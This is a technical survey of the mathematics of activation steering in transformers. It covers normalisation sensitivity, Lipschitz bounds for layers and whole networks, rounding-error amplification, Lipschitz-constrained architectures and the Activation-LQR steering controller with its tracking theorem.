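Attention alone can become arbitrarily sensitive as its inputs grow, and LayerNorm is most sensitive when a token's entries barely vary. Emadi proves that a complete pre-normalised layer with a Lipschitz MLP still has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. The bound multiplies 316 by the bound for attention, and the two bad cases can coincide. Kim and colleagues prove that attention has no global Lipschitz constant by placing one token at zero and the others far away. LayerNorm can produce a similar arrangement,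 because it maps a token with nearly equal entries almost to zero if the bias is zero, while the other tokens can still have length √d.

Ordinary activations are far from this case. For d = 768, the steep part of the ramp ends at a centred length of about 0.09, so to reach it an operator would have to add a vector that cancels the activation almost exactly. If every activation in question has a centred length of at least 20, the maximum slope drops from 316 to 1.39. That lower limit is an extra assumption, which the proof has to establish for both steered and unsteered states.

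### A steering strength becomes an angle

The next sub-layer receives only the direction of the steered activation, so the strength of a steering vector matters only through the angle by which it turns the activation. If the steering vector v is perpendicular to the activation h, this angle is arctan(‖v‖/‖h‖). The table is for d = 768, unit gain and mean-zero vectors. Its last column is ‖v‖ times the slope of the normalisation at the unsteered activation.

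| Length of h | Length of v | Angle turned | Change in normalised vector | Change predicted by the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5.7° | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 20 | 11.3° | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 26.6° | 12.7 | 13.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 45° | 21.2 | 27.7 |
| 20 | 200 | 84.3° | 37.2 | 277 |

Superposition nearly holds for the activation of length 100. For the activation of length 20, doubling v raises the angle from 26.6 to 45 degrees, rather than to the 53.1 degrees that superposition predicts, and no perpendicular vector can turn the activation by 90 degrees or more. The linear prediction is close when v is short compared with h, but useless once v is much longer than h.

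If v makes an angle φ with h, the activation turns by an angle θ with

tan θ = ‖v‖ sin φ / (‖h‖ + ‖v‖ cos φ)

as long as the denominator is positive. For lengths 20 and 10, this gives 19 degrees when φ is 60 degrees and 30 degrees when φ is 120 degrees. The same steering vector therefore turns an activation less if it already points partly along the vector.

Superposition fails most clearly when the added vectors lie along the activation h itself. Suppose h has length 20 and an operator adds a vector of length 15 in the opposite direction. The sum has length 5 and still points along h, so the normalised vector hardly changes. If the operator adds the same vector twice, the sum has length 10 and points the opposite way, so the normalised vector reverses, even though each addition alone would hardly change it.

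The final normalisation does the same to the next-token scores. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* treats the scale of this normalisation as fixed, which makes a head's direct contribution to the difference between two scores linear. This is reasonable when the contribution is small. But if the final activation has length 100 and a perpendicular steering vector of the same length is added to it, fixing the scale gives a component of 27.7 along the steering vector after normalisation, while the true value is 19.6. The original components also shrink by 29%, which the fixed-scale calculation omits.

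### One strength for layers with different norms

In pre-normalised models, the length of the residual stream vector usually grows with depth. *Intrinsic Structure* reports this growth, and an optimal-control analysis from October 2025 found that the mean absolute value and variance of the entries both rose across the layers of a trained GPT-2 XL. The rise stayed below the analysis's exponential upper limit, although others have observed exponential growth. An operator who wants to steer a particular token has to measure the length of its vector at each layer, because averages over all entries do not give that length.

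If an activation in the residual stream has length 20 at an early layer and 100 at a late one, adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns it by 26.6 degrees at the early layer and 5.7 degrees at the late one. Turning the activation by 10 degrees at both layers takes a vector of length 3.5 at the early layer and 17.6 at the late one. When layers are compared using a fixed vector length, early layers may therefore respond more strongly simply because their activations are shorter.

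Vectors computed as a difference of means partly correct for this. If every recorded activation at a later layer were five times as long, the difference would be too, and the same multiplier would turn the activation by the same angle. Rescaling each layer's vector to unit length removes this correction.

An early addition also loses influence as the stream grows. Suppose later layers neither amplify nor remove the vector of length 10. The vector turns the next sub-layer's input by 26.6 degrees when the rest of the stream has length 20, but by only 5.7 degrees when the rest has grown to length 100. If an operator instead adds the same vector at each of five successive layers, where the rest of the stream has lengths 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, the total added is 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the angle stays at 26.6 degrees. Real layers respond to the steering, so these figures describe only the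 part of the vector that the residual connection carries forward.

### Where the normalisation sits

The three common placements, written for one sub-layer f, are

- post-normalisation: x⁺ = Norm(x + f(x))
- pre-normalisation: x⁺ = x + f(Norm(x))
- peri-normalisation: x⁺ = x + Norm(f(Norm(x)))

The original transformer used post-normalisation. The open models OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use peri-normalisation, which adds a second normalisation to each sub-layer's output.

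With unit gain and no bias, post-normalisation gives every token length √d after each sub-layer, so one steering strength produces similar angles at all depths. But it also rescales the steering vector. If x and f(x) are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is √2 times as long as x, and normalisation divides a small perpendicular steering vector by √2. At this rate, after the 24 sub-layers of a 12-block model, the part that travels only through the residual connections shrinks to 1/4,096 of its original length. Emadi proves that this part decays geometrically if every layer divides by more than it multiplies, but does not test whether trained models meet the condition. The attention and MLP terms can also carry the vector forward or restore it.

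With pre-normalisation, the Jacobian of each sub-layer is I + Jₖ, so the expanded product over depth includes an identity term. An added vector therefore has a path that no normalisation shrinks, but the other terms can still cancel it. In Emadi's example, layers alternately multiply the state by 1 + a and 1 − a. For a = 0.5, each pair of layers multiplies the state by 0.75, and about 0.1% of it remains after 48 layers.

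### Growth bounds from optimal control

The October 2025 analysis treats depth as continuous time and training as a control problem, in which one chooses the velocity f of the token vectors to minimise the expected loss at the end. At an optimum, f must be the permitted velocity that moves the state fastest towards a lower loss. With pre-normalisation, nothing limits the length of f, so no choice is fastest and the problem is ill-posed. Post-normalisation keeps the state on an ellipsoid but does not limit its speed along the surface. Under peri-normalisation, f itself lies on an ellipsoid, and exactly one choice is best unless the loss is locally flat.

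This result assumes that f can be any function of the permitted kind, with no penalty on its size, and that the gains and biases of the output normalisation are fixed. A trained network has finite weights, and training adjusts the gains along with everything else. The theorem therefore shows that the idealised problem does not limit the size of updates, but it does not imply that gradient descent will find enormous ones.

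For peri-normalised networks with D blocks, the analysis proves

‖X_D‖ ≤ ‖X₀‖ + 2D√(nd) · (γ_max + β_max)

where X is the table of n token vectors, and γ_max and β_max are the largest gain and bias of the output normalisations. The mean absolute value of the entries then grows at most linearly with depth and their variance at most quadratically. For one token in a 12-block model with d = 768, unit gain and no bias, each of the 24 updates has length at most 27.7, so the stream can lengthen by at most 665. If the updates were all perpendicular to one another, their sum would have length 136.

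For pre-normalised models trained with weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), the analysis gives a bound proportional to (1 + C)ᴰ, with a proof written out for a single attention head and RMSNorm. This exponential bound is loose, so the contrast between linear and exponential growth is not decisive. Attention averages normalised vectors, so the length of a head's update is at most the norm of its value and output matrices times the length of the longest normalised vector. Normalisation limits the length of the MLP's input in the same way. If the same bound holds for the weights of every layer, a pre-normalised stream also grows at most linearly. Sustained exponential growth would require weights or gains that keep increasing in later layers.

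Under peri-normalisation, the output gain and bias set the size of an update, and one can read both directly from the model. Under pre-normalisation, the weight matrices set it, and large weights also produce large gradients. Since the input to a sub-layer is bounded, a very large output requires large weights, and the sub-layer's Jacobian grows in proportion to them. Peri-normalisation cancels this effect. Doubling the last weight matrix doubles the sub-layer's output and Jacobian, but it also halves the slope of the output normalisation, because that slope is inversely proportional to the length of the normalisation's input. The product of the slope and the Jacobian is therefore unchanged, apart from the effect of ε.

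### Training experiments

The October 2025 analysis used GPT-2 models trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. With the 124-million-parameter model and 20,000 updates per run, pre-normalised training diverged in one of five runs with weight decay and three of five without. None of the ten peri-normalised runs diverged. Without any normalisation, all five runs with weight decay diverged. In a second set of experiments, some models also multiplied each sub-layer's update by 0.1. The table gives validation loss, where lower is better.

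| Parameters | Pre, full update | Pre, update × 0.1 | Peri, full update | Peri, update × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 5.43 | 3.13 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| 774 million | 2.90 | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.89 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.89 | 2.87 |

The large gap in the first row comes from unstable training of the smallest pre-normalised model. Where training succeeded, the normalisation placements hardly differ, though the other training settings had been tuned for pre-normalisation. Smaller updates also considerably slowed the growth of activations in GPT-2 XL without increasing the loss.

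Emadi also trained three post-normalised counterparts of the models used to measure θ, again for only 2,000 updates. The pre-normalised models reached a loss of about 4.51. One post-normalised model reached 4.98, and the other two stalled near 7.67. In the stalled models, the gradients for the parameters of the first 34 blocks were at most 7 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.04 in the last block. The early layers of these models barely trained, which is consistent with the absence of an identity path, but the experiment does not isolate that cause.

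### Stable training and sensitivity at inference

Neither set of experiments added a vector to a trained model's activations. The October 2025 analysis does prove a bound on how far apart two inputs can end up in a peri-normalised network:

‖X_D − Y_D‖ ≤ ‖X₀ − Y₀‖ + 4D√(nd) · γ_max

For one token in the 12-block example, the second term is 1,330, so the bound allows the outputs for two identical inputs to be 1,330 apart, even though they are equal. For a steering vector of length 10 at the input, it allows a deviation of 1,340. The bound follows only from the limited length of every update, so it doesn't show how the network responds to a small change.

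Peri-normalisation can even increase sensitivity, because it divides by a standard deviation twice. If an MLP's output has length 0.5, the output normalisation stretches it to 27.7, and a change of 0.1 at right angles to it grows to about 5.5. Pre-normalisation would add that change to the residual stream at its original size. In the worst case, the two normalisations together contribute a factor of 1/ε, or 100,000, compared with 316 for pre-normalisation.

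Moderate gradients during training do not rule out strong amplification either. Backpropagation multiplies the transposed Jacobian by one vector, the gradient of the loss, so for each training example it only shows how the map scales that one combination of outputs. Suppose the map from a middle layer to the end has the Jacobian diag(1, 100) and the loss depends only on the first output. The gradient has the same length at the middle layer as at the end, so training looks stable, but the map makes a steering vector along the second coordinate 100 times as long.

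## Lipschitz bounds for a whole network

The bounds for attention, the MLP and normalisation each cover one sub-layer. An operator who adds a vector at a middle layer needs a bound for everything between that layer and the next-token scores. The simplest method multiplies the bounds of the sub-layers, but for standard transformers the product is extremely large. Developers can keep it small by building limits into the network before training, but so far this has greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

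### How the bounds combine

If f and g have Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂, their sum has a constant of at most L₁ + L₂, and applying one after the other gives a constant of at most L₁L₂. In a residual step x + f(x), the input x alone has constant 1, so if f (including its normalisation) has constant L, the step has a constant of at most 1 + L. For N sub-layers in a row,

Lip ≤ (1 + L₁)(1 + L₂) ⋯ (1 + L_N)

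A model with 32 blocks has 64 sub-layers. The bound is about 450 if L is 0.1 for each sub-layer, and about 3 × 10²⁵ if L is 1.5. Only the sub-layers after the intervention count, so for a vector added when 16 sub-layers remain, the bound is 4.6 if L is 0.1 and 2.3 million if L is 1.5.

Even 1.5 is optimistic for standard components. Emadi's length-independent bound for one attention head was 193, even with weight matrices of norm 1. Twelve such attention sub-layers give a product of about 3 × 10²⁷, before counting the MLPs and the slope of the normalisation.

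### Why the product is loose

The product equals the true constant only if every layer stretches the direction that the previous layer stretched. Suppose odd layers multiply the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.5, and even layers do the reverse. Each sub-layer then has L = 1, so the bound for 64 of them is 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. But every pair of layers returns its input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

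Two layers also need not reach their worst cases on the same input. Let clip(t) limit t to the range from −1 to 1. The layer x + clip(x) has slope 2 for x between −1 and 1 and slope 1 elsewhere. Suppose the next layer is y + clip(y − 10), which has slope 2 only for y between 9 and 11. The first layer maps the inputs where its slope is 2 to values between −2 and 2, where the second layer has slope 1. The Lipschitz constant of the pair is therefore 2, while the product of the two layers' constants is 4.

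Like the small-gain method, the term 1 + L does not account for signs. If a sub-layer outputs −0.5x, adding it to the residual x gives 0.5x, which halves every difference between inputs, but the bound is 1.5. Over 64 such sub-layers, the bound grows to about 2 × 10¹¹ while the actual differences shrink almost to zero.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes the product of matrix norms for feed-forward networks as a bound requiring little computation but typically loose. SeqLip tightens this bound by checking how closely the most-stretched directions of neighbouring layers align. Computing the exact constant is too hard for large networks, so one usually has a proven upper bound and measured lower bounds. The measurements give only lower bounds because the network may be more sensitive at an untested input.

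For whole language models, the certified bound can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with a certified constant of 10²⁶⁴. Its largest activation entry on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. This is only indirect evidence that the bound is loose, because a function can have small outputs and still be steep. However, the bound does depend on activation size. If every weight matrix has the largest norm allowed in training, a calculation from the paper's formulas gives a limit on activation growth of about 47-fold per block, or about 10²⁰ after 12 blocks. The attention bound contains the product of two such activation norms in every block, and these products account for most of the 264 orders of magnitude.

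### Rounding errors as a natural experiment

Computers round numbers at every step of a forward pass, so each layer adds a small disturbance that later layers can amplify. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*, bound the resulting error at the output. For L identical blocks with one attention head each, their bound grows like

(1 + 4√d · s · κ)ᴸ

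where d is the width, s measures the size of the query and key matrices, and κ is the condition number of their product, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. If s and κ are both 1 and d is 20, the base is about 19, which gives roughly 10⁵¹ for 40 blocks. Budzinskiy and colleagues say themselves that they overestimate the base generously.

They also simulated 40 identical blocks of width 20, with 5,000 random choices of weights and inputs. The mean relative error grew almost exponentially with depth, so exponential growth is not merely an artefact of the proof. But the median error was orders of magnitude lower than the mean, so a few very large errors dominated the mean. When they scaled up the query-key product, the error grew roughly linearly with the scale in 10-block networks and quadratically in 20-block ones. The networks had random weights, and they deliberately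 raised the condition number, so these growth rates need not apply to trained models.

Baek (2025), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, provides evidence from GPT-2. The theory uses the same kind of product, but with the Jacobian norms at the states that the model actually visits:

relative output error ≲ u · Σⱼ (Mⱼ/‖x_N‖) · (1 + ρⱼ₊₁) ⋯ (1 + ρ_N)

Here u is the relative error of a single rounding, Mⱼ sets the size of the rounding error that layer j adds, ‖x_N‖ is the size of the final state, and ρₖ is the norm of the Jacobian of layer k's update. The formula drops terms in u², so it is an estimate for small errors, not a guaranteed bound.

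Baek tested a practical version of this formula in 18 runs, comparing low-precision passes with 32-bit passes. The predicted error had an average correlation of 0.37 with the actual error. Without the factors for later layers, the correlation was 0.21, and including them improved the prediction in 17 of the 18 runs. Later layers therefore do amplify error, and the amplification is partly predictable, but the predictions account for only about 14% of the variation in actual error. The practical version also replaces the exact Jacobian norms with substitutes that take less computation, which may explain part of the gap between predicted and actual error.

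The errors themselves were small. In a separate training experiment with 16-bit passes, Baek compared three ways of choosing which normalisation layers to stabilise. The average relative error at the end was between 0.12% and 0.13%, and the average of each run's largest error ranged from 0.31% to 0.85%. The typical error after all the layers of GPT-2 was therefore two to three times the most that rounding can change a single number in this 16-bit format, which is about 0.05%.

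This is reassuring about arbitrary small disturbances, but less so about steering. Rounding errors point in many unrelated directions, and some cancel. An operator picks a steering vector because the model responds to it, so the vector may well lie in a direction that later layers amplify. The relative error is also the error divided by the length of the final state, so it hides some of the error's growth if the residual stream lengthens with depth.

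### Training with limited weight matrices

A developer who wants a small certified constant has to change the residual connection and limit the weights. Newhouse and colleagues replace x + f(x) with a weighted average,

x⁺ = (1 − 1/N)x + (1/N)f(x)

where N is the number of residual connections. If f has constant L, each step now has a constant of at most 1 + (L − 1)/N. With 64 steps and L = 1.5, the whole stack has a bound of about 1.65 instead of 3 × 10²⁵, and with L = 1 the bound is exactly 1 at any depth. However, the factor 1/N also shrinks every update. A model that needs large updates must use larger weights, which raise L again.

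They also remove all normalisation layers, divide GELU by its maximum slope, and scale the attention scores by 1/d instead of 1/√d. If the queries, keys and values have root-mean-square size at most 1, the attention operation then has Lipschitz constant 1. For larger inputs, the bound on this constant is the size of the values times the larger of the query and key sizes. Computing the certificate therefore takes two passes through the layers. The first bounds the activations, and the second uses those bounds to limit the sensitivity.

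Limiting the weights requires controlling their singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions. The largest singular value is called the operator norm or spectral norm. *Spectral normalisation* divides the matrix by a number so that the norm meets its target, which shrinks all the singular values by the same factor. The *spectral soft cap* of Newhouse and colleagues mainly shrinks the largest ones. It replaces each singular value σ by σ − ασ³ and then applies σ + ασ³ to the result. Matrix multiplications apply both steps to all the singular values at once, without computing them individually.

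Suppose the cap is 1 and a training step raises one singular value to 1.01. With α = 0.058, the soft cap brings it back to 1.00, while a singular value of 0.5 changes only to 0.4997. Newhouse and colleagues prove that a suitable α always exists for the Muon optimiser, because the norm of each of its updates is at most the learning rate. The proof does not cover the more common optimiser AdamW, which does not limit its updates in this way.

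Their largest experiments used models with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text. In the table, accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly. The cap is the target for each weight matrix's norm, which is rescaled for the matrix's shape. The hard cap is a variant that cuts off singular values more sharply. LipsFormer is an earlier Lipschitz transformer that does not limit its weights during training.

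| Model | Cap | Certified constant | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| Spectral hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 0.7 billion |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 0.7 billion |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 0.7 billion |
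| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |

Only the model in the second row has a constant that could be useful in practice, and it correctly predicts little more than half as many tokens as the baseline. The model that matched the baseline had a constant of 10²⁶⁴ and needed four times as much training text. The weight limits did allow models to train stably without normalisation, while the same architecture diverged without the limits. The approximate normalisation of the weights let their norms exceed the target by about 10%, so a strict certificate has to use the norms of the finished weights.

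A small Lipschitz constant hurt performance much less in a small model. A transformer with three blocks and two million parameters, trained on Shakespeare one character at a time, had a certified constant below 2 and an accuracy of 60%. Its loss was 1.29, better than a published baseline's 1.47, though the baseline used a different optimiser and may not have been well tuned. Newhouse and colleagues chose the caps and scaling factors by trial and error, so better choices might also narrow the gap at 145 million parameters.

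A network with a lower certified Lipschitz constant can also be more robust. One comparison used two small image classifiers, both about 45% accurate on undisturbed images, with certified constants of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The first lost accuracy more slowly under deliberate attacks. The two were also trained with different optimisers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constant.

### Blocks that take gradient steps

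Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, avoid the factor 1 + L by designing each update to point downhill on a convex function. Their MLP block is

x⁺ = x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²

The second weight matrix is the negative transpose of the first. Where the block is differentiable, its Jacobian is I − τWᵀDW, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active hidden unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so the Jacobian, which is symmetric, has eigenvalues between −1 and 1, and the block never increases the distance between two inputs. The general rule, which does not account for the minus sign, gives a bound of 3 per block at the largest step size, or about 3 × 10³⁰ over 64 blocks.

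The attention block uses the same idea. Let y₁, …, yₙ be the tokens that x attends to, with weights pⱼ proportional to exp(xᵀAyⱼ). Then

x⁺ = x − η Σⱼ pⱼAyⱼ

The sum is the gradient of the logarithm of Σⱼ exp(xᵀAyⱼ), a convex function of x. This is true only because the same matrix A produces both the scores and the values, whereas standard attention learns separate matrices for them. The block's Jacobian is I − ηC, where C is the weighted covariance of the vectors Ayⱼ, so the covariance that makes ordinary attention so sensitive enters with a minus sign. If R is the largest length of any Ayⱼ in the permitted region and η is at most 2/R², the block never increases the distance between two values of x.

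This guarantee holds for a fixed context. If the context changes too, the output can change by at most a further C times the distance between the two contexts, where C is a finite constant. This distance is how far the tokens must move on average to turn one context into the other. C depends on the region and the number of layers. Furuya and colleagues do not compute it, and nobody else has. In a text of n tokens, adding a vector v to one token moves the context by at most ‖v‖/n. If an operator reads the output at that same token, that output moves by at most (1 + C/n)‖v‖. Steering every position by v moves the context by up to ‖v‖, so the limit becomes (1 + C)‖v‖.

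Furuya and colleagues prove that, despite these constraints, their transformers can approximate any scalar function on a closed, bounded region, provided the function is 1-Lipschitz in x and has a prescribed Lipschitz constant in the context. The theorem does not bound the network size required, and it covers a single output number rather than a vector of next-token scores. They report no experiments. They note that the permitted step size depends on the region containing each layer's inputs, which is hard to estimate, so the design is not yet a practical way to build a certified language model.

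### Contracting implicit networks

An implicit network has no fixed stack of layers. It computes its hidden state x by solving an equation. For an input u and an output y, Jafarpour and colleagues study

x = φ(Ax + Bu), y = Cx + Du

where φ acts on each entry and has slopes between 0 and 1. The solution x is an equilibrium. To guarantee exactly one solution, they take the sum of each row of A, with the diagonal entry keeping its sign and all other entries replaced by their absolute values. If the largest such sum, m, is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, and a damped iteration finds it from any starting point.

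When the largest entry serves as the measure of length, the constant from input to output is at most

‖B‖‖C‖/(1 − max(m, 0)) + ‖D‖

The bound does not depend on depth, because the network effectively has infinitely many layers and the effects of earlier steps fade. With one hidden unit, B = C = 1 and D = 0, the bound is 10 for A = 0.9 and 1 for A = −3. A test based only on the size of A would reject the second network, even though its strong negative feedback makes it less sensitive.

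Steering such a network differs from steering a stack of layers. Changing the state x once during the iteration has no effect, because the iteration still returns to the same solution. Adding a vector v inside φ at every step moves the solution by at most ‖v‖/(1 − max(m, 0)).

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with 100 hidden units reached 97.7% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 97.6% for two earlier kinds of implicit network. Penalising the Lipschitz bound during training reduced it about a hundredfold. Jafarpour and colleagues also tested a convolutional version on the small colour images of CIFAR-10, where it resisted attacks better than one of the earlier kinds, though none of these networks contains attention.

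Pethick brings the approach closer to language models by bounding attention for transformers that repeat a block. One variant passes each head's output through a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. If the ungated heads have constant K and their outputs have length at most M, the gated heads have a constant of at most

‖W_O‖ · (K + M‖W_a‖/4)

where W_O is the output matrix and ‖W_a‖ is the length of the longest row of the gate's weights. The factor 1/4 is the steepest slope of the gate's sigmoid function. For a special kind of attention called Sinkhorn attention, K and M do not depend on the length of the text, so the complete bound does not either.

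### What a small constant gives an intervener

Suppose the map from the steered layer to the next-token scores has a certified Lipschitz constant K. Adding a vector v then changes the scores by at most K‖v‖ in Euclidean length, and the difference between any two scores by at most √2·K‖v‖. Halving v halves both bounds. With K = 10 and a vector of length 0.5, no difference can change by more than about 7.1, so the steered model still ranks the same token first on every prompt where that token led by more than this before steering. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a network with a built-in bound yields such robustness certificates from a single forward pass.

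The constant has to be small relative to the differences between scores. Dividing all of a model's scores by 1,000 also divides its constant by 1,000, but it leaves their ranking unchanged and shrinks the differences between them by the same factor. The choice of norm also matters. For the constant of 10 in their experiment, Newhouse and colleagues take the root mean square of the change in each token's vector and use the largest of these values. If a change to one token has a root mean square of 0.1, the scores at any position can change by a root mean square of up to 1. With about 50,000 possible next tokens, a single score could then move by more than 200 if all the others stayed fixed, so a certificate for individual scores needs a different norm.

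The same inequality limits the intended effect of steering. If the desired token trails by 8 and K is 10, a vector shorter than about 0.57 cannot put it first. A longer vector might, but the bound does not guarantee it, because a network whose later layers did not depend on v would also satisfy every upper bound.

Showing that the edit does not disappear requires a lower bound. If every sub-layer has L < 1, each residual connection preserves at least a fraction 1 − L of the length of any difference. For 64 sub-layers with L = 0.1, adding a vector of length 1 produces a change in the final activation of length between 0.0012 and 450. The lower bound guarantees some effect, but the change could point in any direction, including one that makes the desired token less likely.

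## Linearising along a trajectory and bounding the error

A Lipschitz bound for a whole network has to cover inputs that no prompt produces, which is one reason it is so large. A network's operator often needs only a bound that holds near the activations of one forward pass. Near those activations, each block is approximately linear, so tools for linear systems apply if the approximation error is bounded.

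### One matrix per layer

Choose a reference activation x̄(k) for each layer, and let δ(k) = x(k) − x̄(k) be the deviation of the actual activation from it. Then

φₖ(x̄(k) + δ) = φₖ(x̄(k)) + Aₖδ + rₖ(δ)

where Aₖ is the Jacobian of block k at x̄(k), and the linearisation remainder rₖ is whatever the matrix misses. If the reference is a real forward pass, dropping rₖ leaves

δ(k+1) ≈ Aₖδ(k) + u(k)

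Linearising along a trajectory gives a linear time-varying system, with a different matrix at each layer. It needs no equilibrium because it describes deviations from the trajectory rather than from a fixed point. A small change at layer m reaches layer N multiplied by the product of the matrices in between.

### Activation-LQR

Skifstad and colleagues built the steering method Activation-LQR on this model. LQR stands for linear quadratic regulator, a standard way to choose the inputs of a linear system. Their reference is the average last-token activation over prompts that show the desired behaviour, for example benign prompts. Subtracting the average over undesired prompts gives a vector of length μₖ with unit direction vₖ. The setpoint for the feature strength vₖᵀx(k) is λμₖ, and the operator chooses a single λ for all layers.

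In the earlier two-dimensional example, the difference of means was (3, 4), with length 5, so λ = 1 sets the target at 5. The activation (2, 1) has feature strength 2, which is 3 short of the target. Adding 3 · (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) closes the gap, and Skifstad and colleagues prove that no other vector of that length or shorter does.

Adding this vector at every layer would ignore what the later layers do with it. LQR plans over the whole stack by minimising

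δ(N)ᵀQ_Nδ(N) + Σₖ [δ(k)ᵀQₖδ(k) + u(k)ᵀRₖu(k)]

where the matrices Q penalise deviations and the matrices R penalise large interventions. The best input is u(k) = −Kₖδ(k). The Riccati recursion computes the gains Kₖ backwards from the last layer, starting with S_N = Q_N:

Kₖ = (Sₖ₊₁ + Rₖ)⁻¹ Sₖ₊₁Aₖ

Sₖ = Qₖ + AₖᵀSₖ₊₁(Aₖ − Kₖ)

The number δᵀSₖδ is the lowest possible cost from layer k onwards. In one dimension, with A, Q and R all equal to 1, the gains for the last three steps, starting from the last, are 0.5, 0.6 and about 0.615. Earlier gains are larger because an uncorrected deviation adds to the cost at more layers.

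Computing Jacobians for a large model takes a lot of time and memory. Skifstad and colleagues therefore compute them once, at the reference, and use the same gains for every prompt and every generated token. During generation, the controller measures the feature strength of the last token and adds

u(k) = (λμₖ − vₖᵀx(k)) Kₖvₖ

The correction's direction, Kₖvₖ, is fixed in advance, but its size depends on the current activation. On Llama-3-8B, applying the correction reduced generation speed from 47 to 34 tokens per second, and the stored gains took up 2 GB of memory.

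### The tracking theorem

An average of activations is usually not a trajectory of the network, because a block applied to one average does not return the next. Let εₖ = x̄(k+1) − φₖ(x̄(k)) be this mismatch. With the input −Kₖδ(k), the deviation follows exactly

δ(k+1) = (Aₖ − Kₖ)δ(k) + rₖ(δ(k)) − εₖ

Suppose that ‖rₖ(δ)‖ ≤ (Lₖ/2)‖δ‖² near the reference, where Lₖ limits how fast the block's Jacobian changes. Applying the equation layer by layer then gives the theorem of Skifstad and colleagues:

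‖δ(k)‖ ≤ ‖Φ(k,1)‖·‖δ(1)‖ + Σᵢ ‖Φ(k,i+1)‖·(‖εᵢ‖ + (Lᵢ/2)‖δ(i)‖²)

The sum runs over the layers before k, and Φ(k,i) is the product of the matrices Aⱼ − Kⱼ from layer i to layer k−1. A corollary bounds the error in feature strength in the same way, using only the component of each term along vₖ.

The proof is short and correct, but its premises are restrictive. The blocks must be twice continuously differentiable, which excludes ReLU. Every deviation must also stay in the region where the bound on rₖ holds, which the theorem does not establish in advance.

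The theorem also assumes a controller that feeds back the whole deviation δ(k), whereas the steering formula feeds back only the error in one feature. Under the steering formula, the matrix that multiplies deviations at each layer is Aₖ − Kₖvₖvₖᵀ instead of Aₖ − Kₖ. Suppose that Aₖ multiplies every vector by 1.2 and Kₖ by 0.5. The theorem's controller shrinks all deviations to 0.7 of their length per layer. The steering formula does this only along vₖ, and a deviation at right angles to vₖ still grows by a factor of 1.2 per layer, or almost ninefold over 12 layers. One can repeat the proof with the correct matrix, but the LQR design does not ensure that the products of these matrices are small.

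The corollary requires that the reference already have the target feature strength. For example, if the undesired prompts have an average feature strength of 2 and μₖ is 5, the reference has strength 7, but λ = 1 sets the target at 5. The bound then needs an extra term for the difference of 2.

Finally, the theorem treats φₖ as a function of the last token alone. This holds within a single pass, because Skifstad and colleagues intervene only on that token and the others stay fixed. But a different prompt has different earlier tokens, which change φₖ. If the new Jacobian at the reference differs from Aₖ by a matrix Eₖ, the error equation gains a term Eₖδ(k). This term is proportional to the deviation, whereas the remainder is quadratic in it, so making deviations smaller does not reduce the term's effect on the factor by which they shrink. If the controlled layer shrinks deviations by a factor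 of 0.9 and Eₖ has norm 0.15, the guaranteed factor is 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05 for deviations of any size, so the bound no longer guarantees that they shrink.

### How large an error the bound tolerates

The balance between shrinking and the remainder is easiest to see with a single number. Let each controlled layer multiply the error by at most 0.9, let L be 0.2 and let the reference be a real trajectory, so that ε = 0. The error δ then satisfies

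δ⁺ ≤ 0.9δ + 0.1δ²

At δ = 1 the right side is exactly 1. Errors below 1 shrink, so an error of 0.5 becomes at most 0.475 after one layer and at most 0.23 after 12. An error of 2 can grow to 2.2 after one layer and 2.46 after two, and the bound after 12 layers is about 170,000. The linear part has the same factor of 0.9 in both cases, so a stable linear model alone does not show that a given steering vector is small enough.

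The actual error need not grow with the bound. The bound of 170,000 comes from applying a local estimate outside its range. Far from the trajectory, the quadratic estimate greatly overestimates the error, because normalisation limits the output of each sub-layer. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that the entries of the later layers' total update stay below a constant, however strong the steering.

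A mismatch in the reference narrows the range of starting errors further. If ε is 0.01 at each layer, the bound settles at 0.11 instead of zero for errors that start below about 0.89. If ε exceeds 0.025, the bound eventually grows without limit, even from a starting error of zero, though this can take many layers. With ε = 0.03 and a starting error of zero, the bound is only 0.23 after 12 layers.

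### How similar the Jacobians are

Reusing one set of gains makes sense only if a layer's Jacobian changes little between prompts. Skifstad and colleagues sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. For each pair, they compared the few output directions that each Jacobian amplifies most, weighted by their singular values, and scored the alignment from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the score was about 0.8 in early and late layers and lower in the middle. For prompts about a single topic, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. Qwen and Llama models gave similar results. In mixed sets, such as programming prompts combined with Japanese or adversarial ones, the Jacobians aligned better within each kind of prompt than across kinds.

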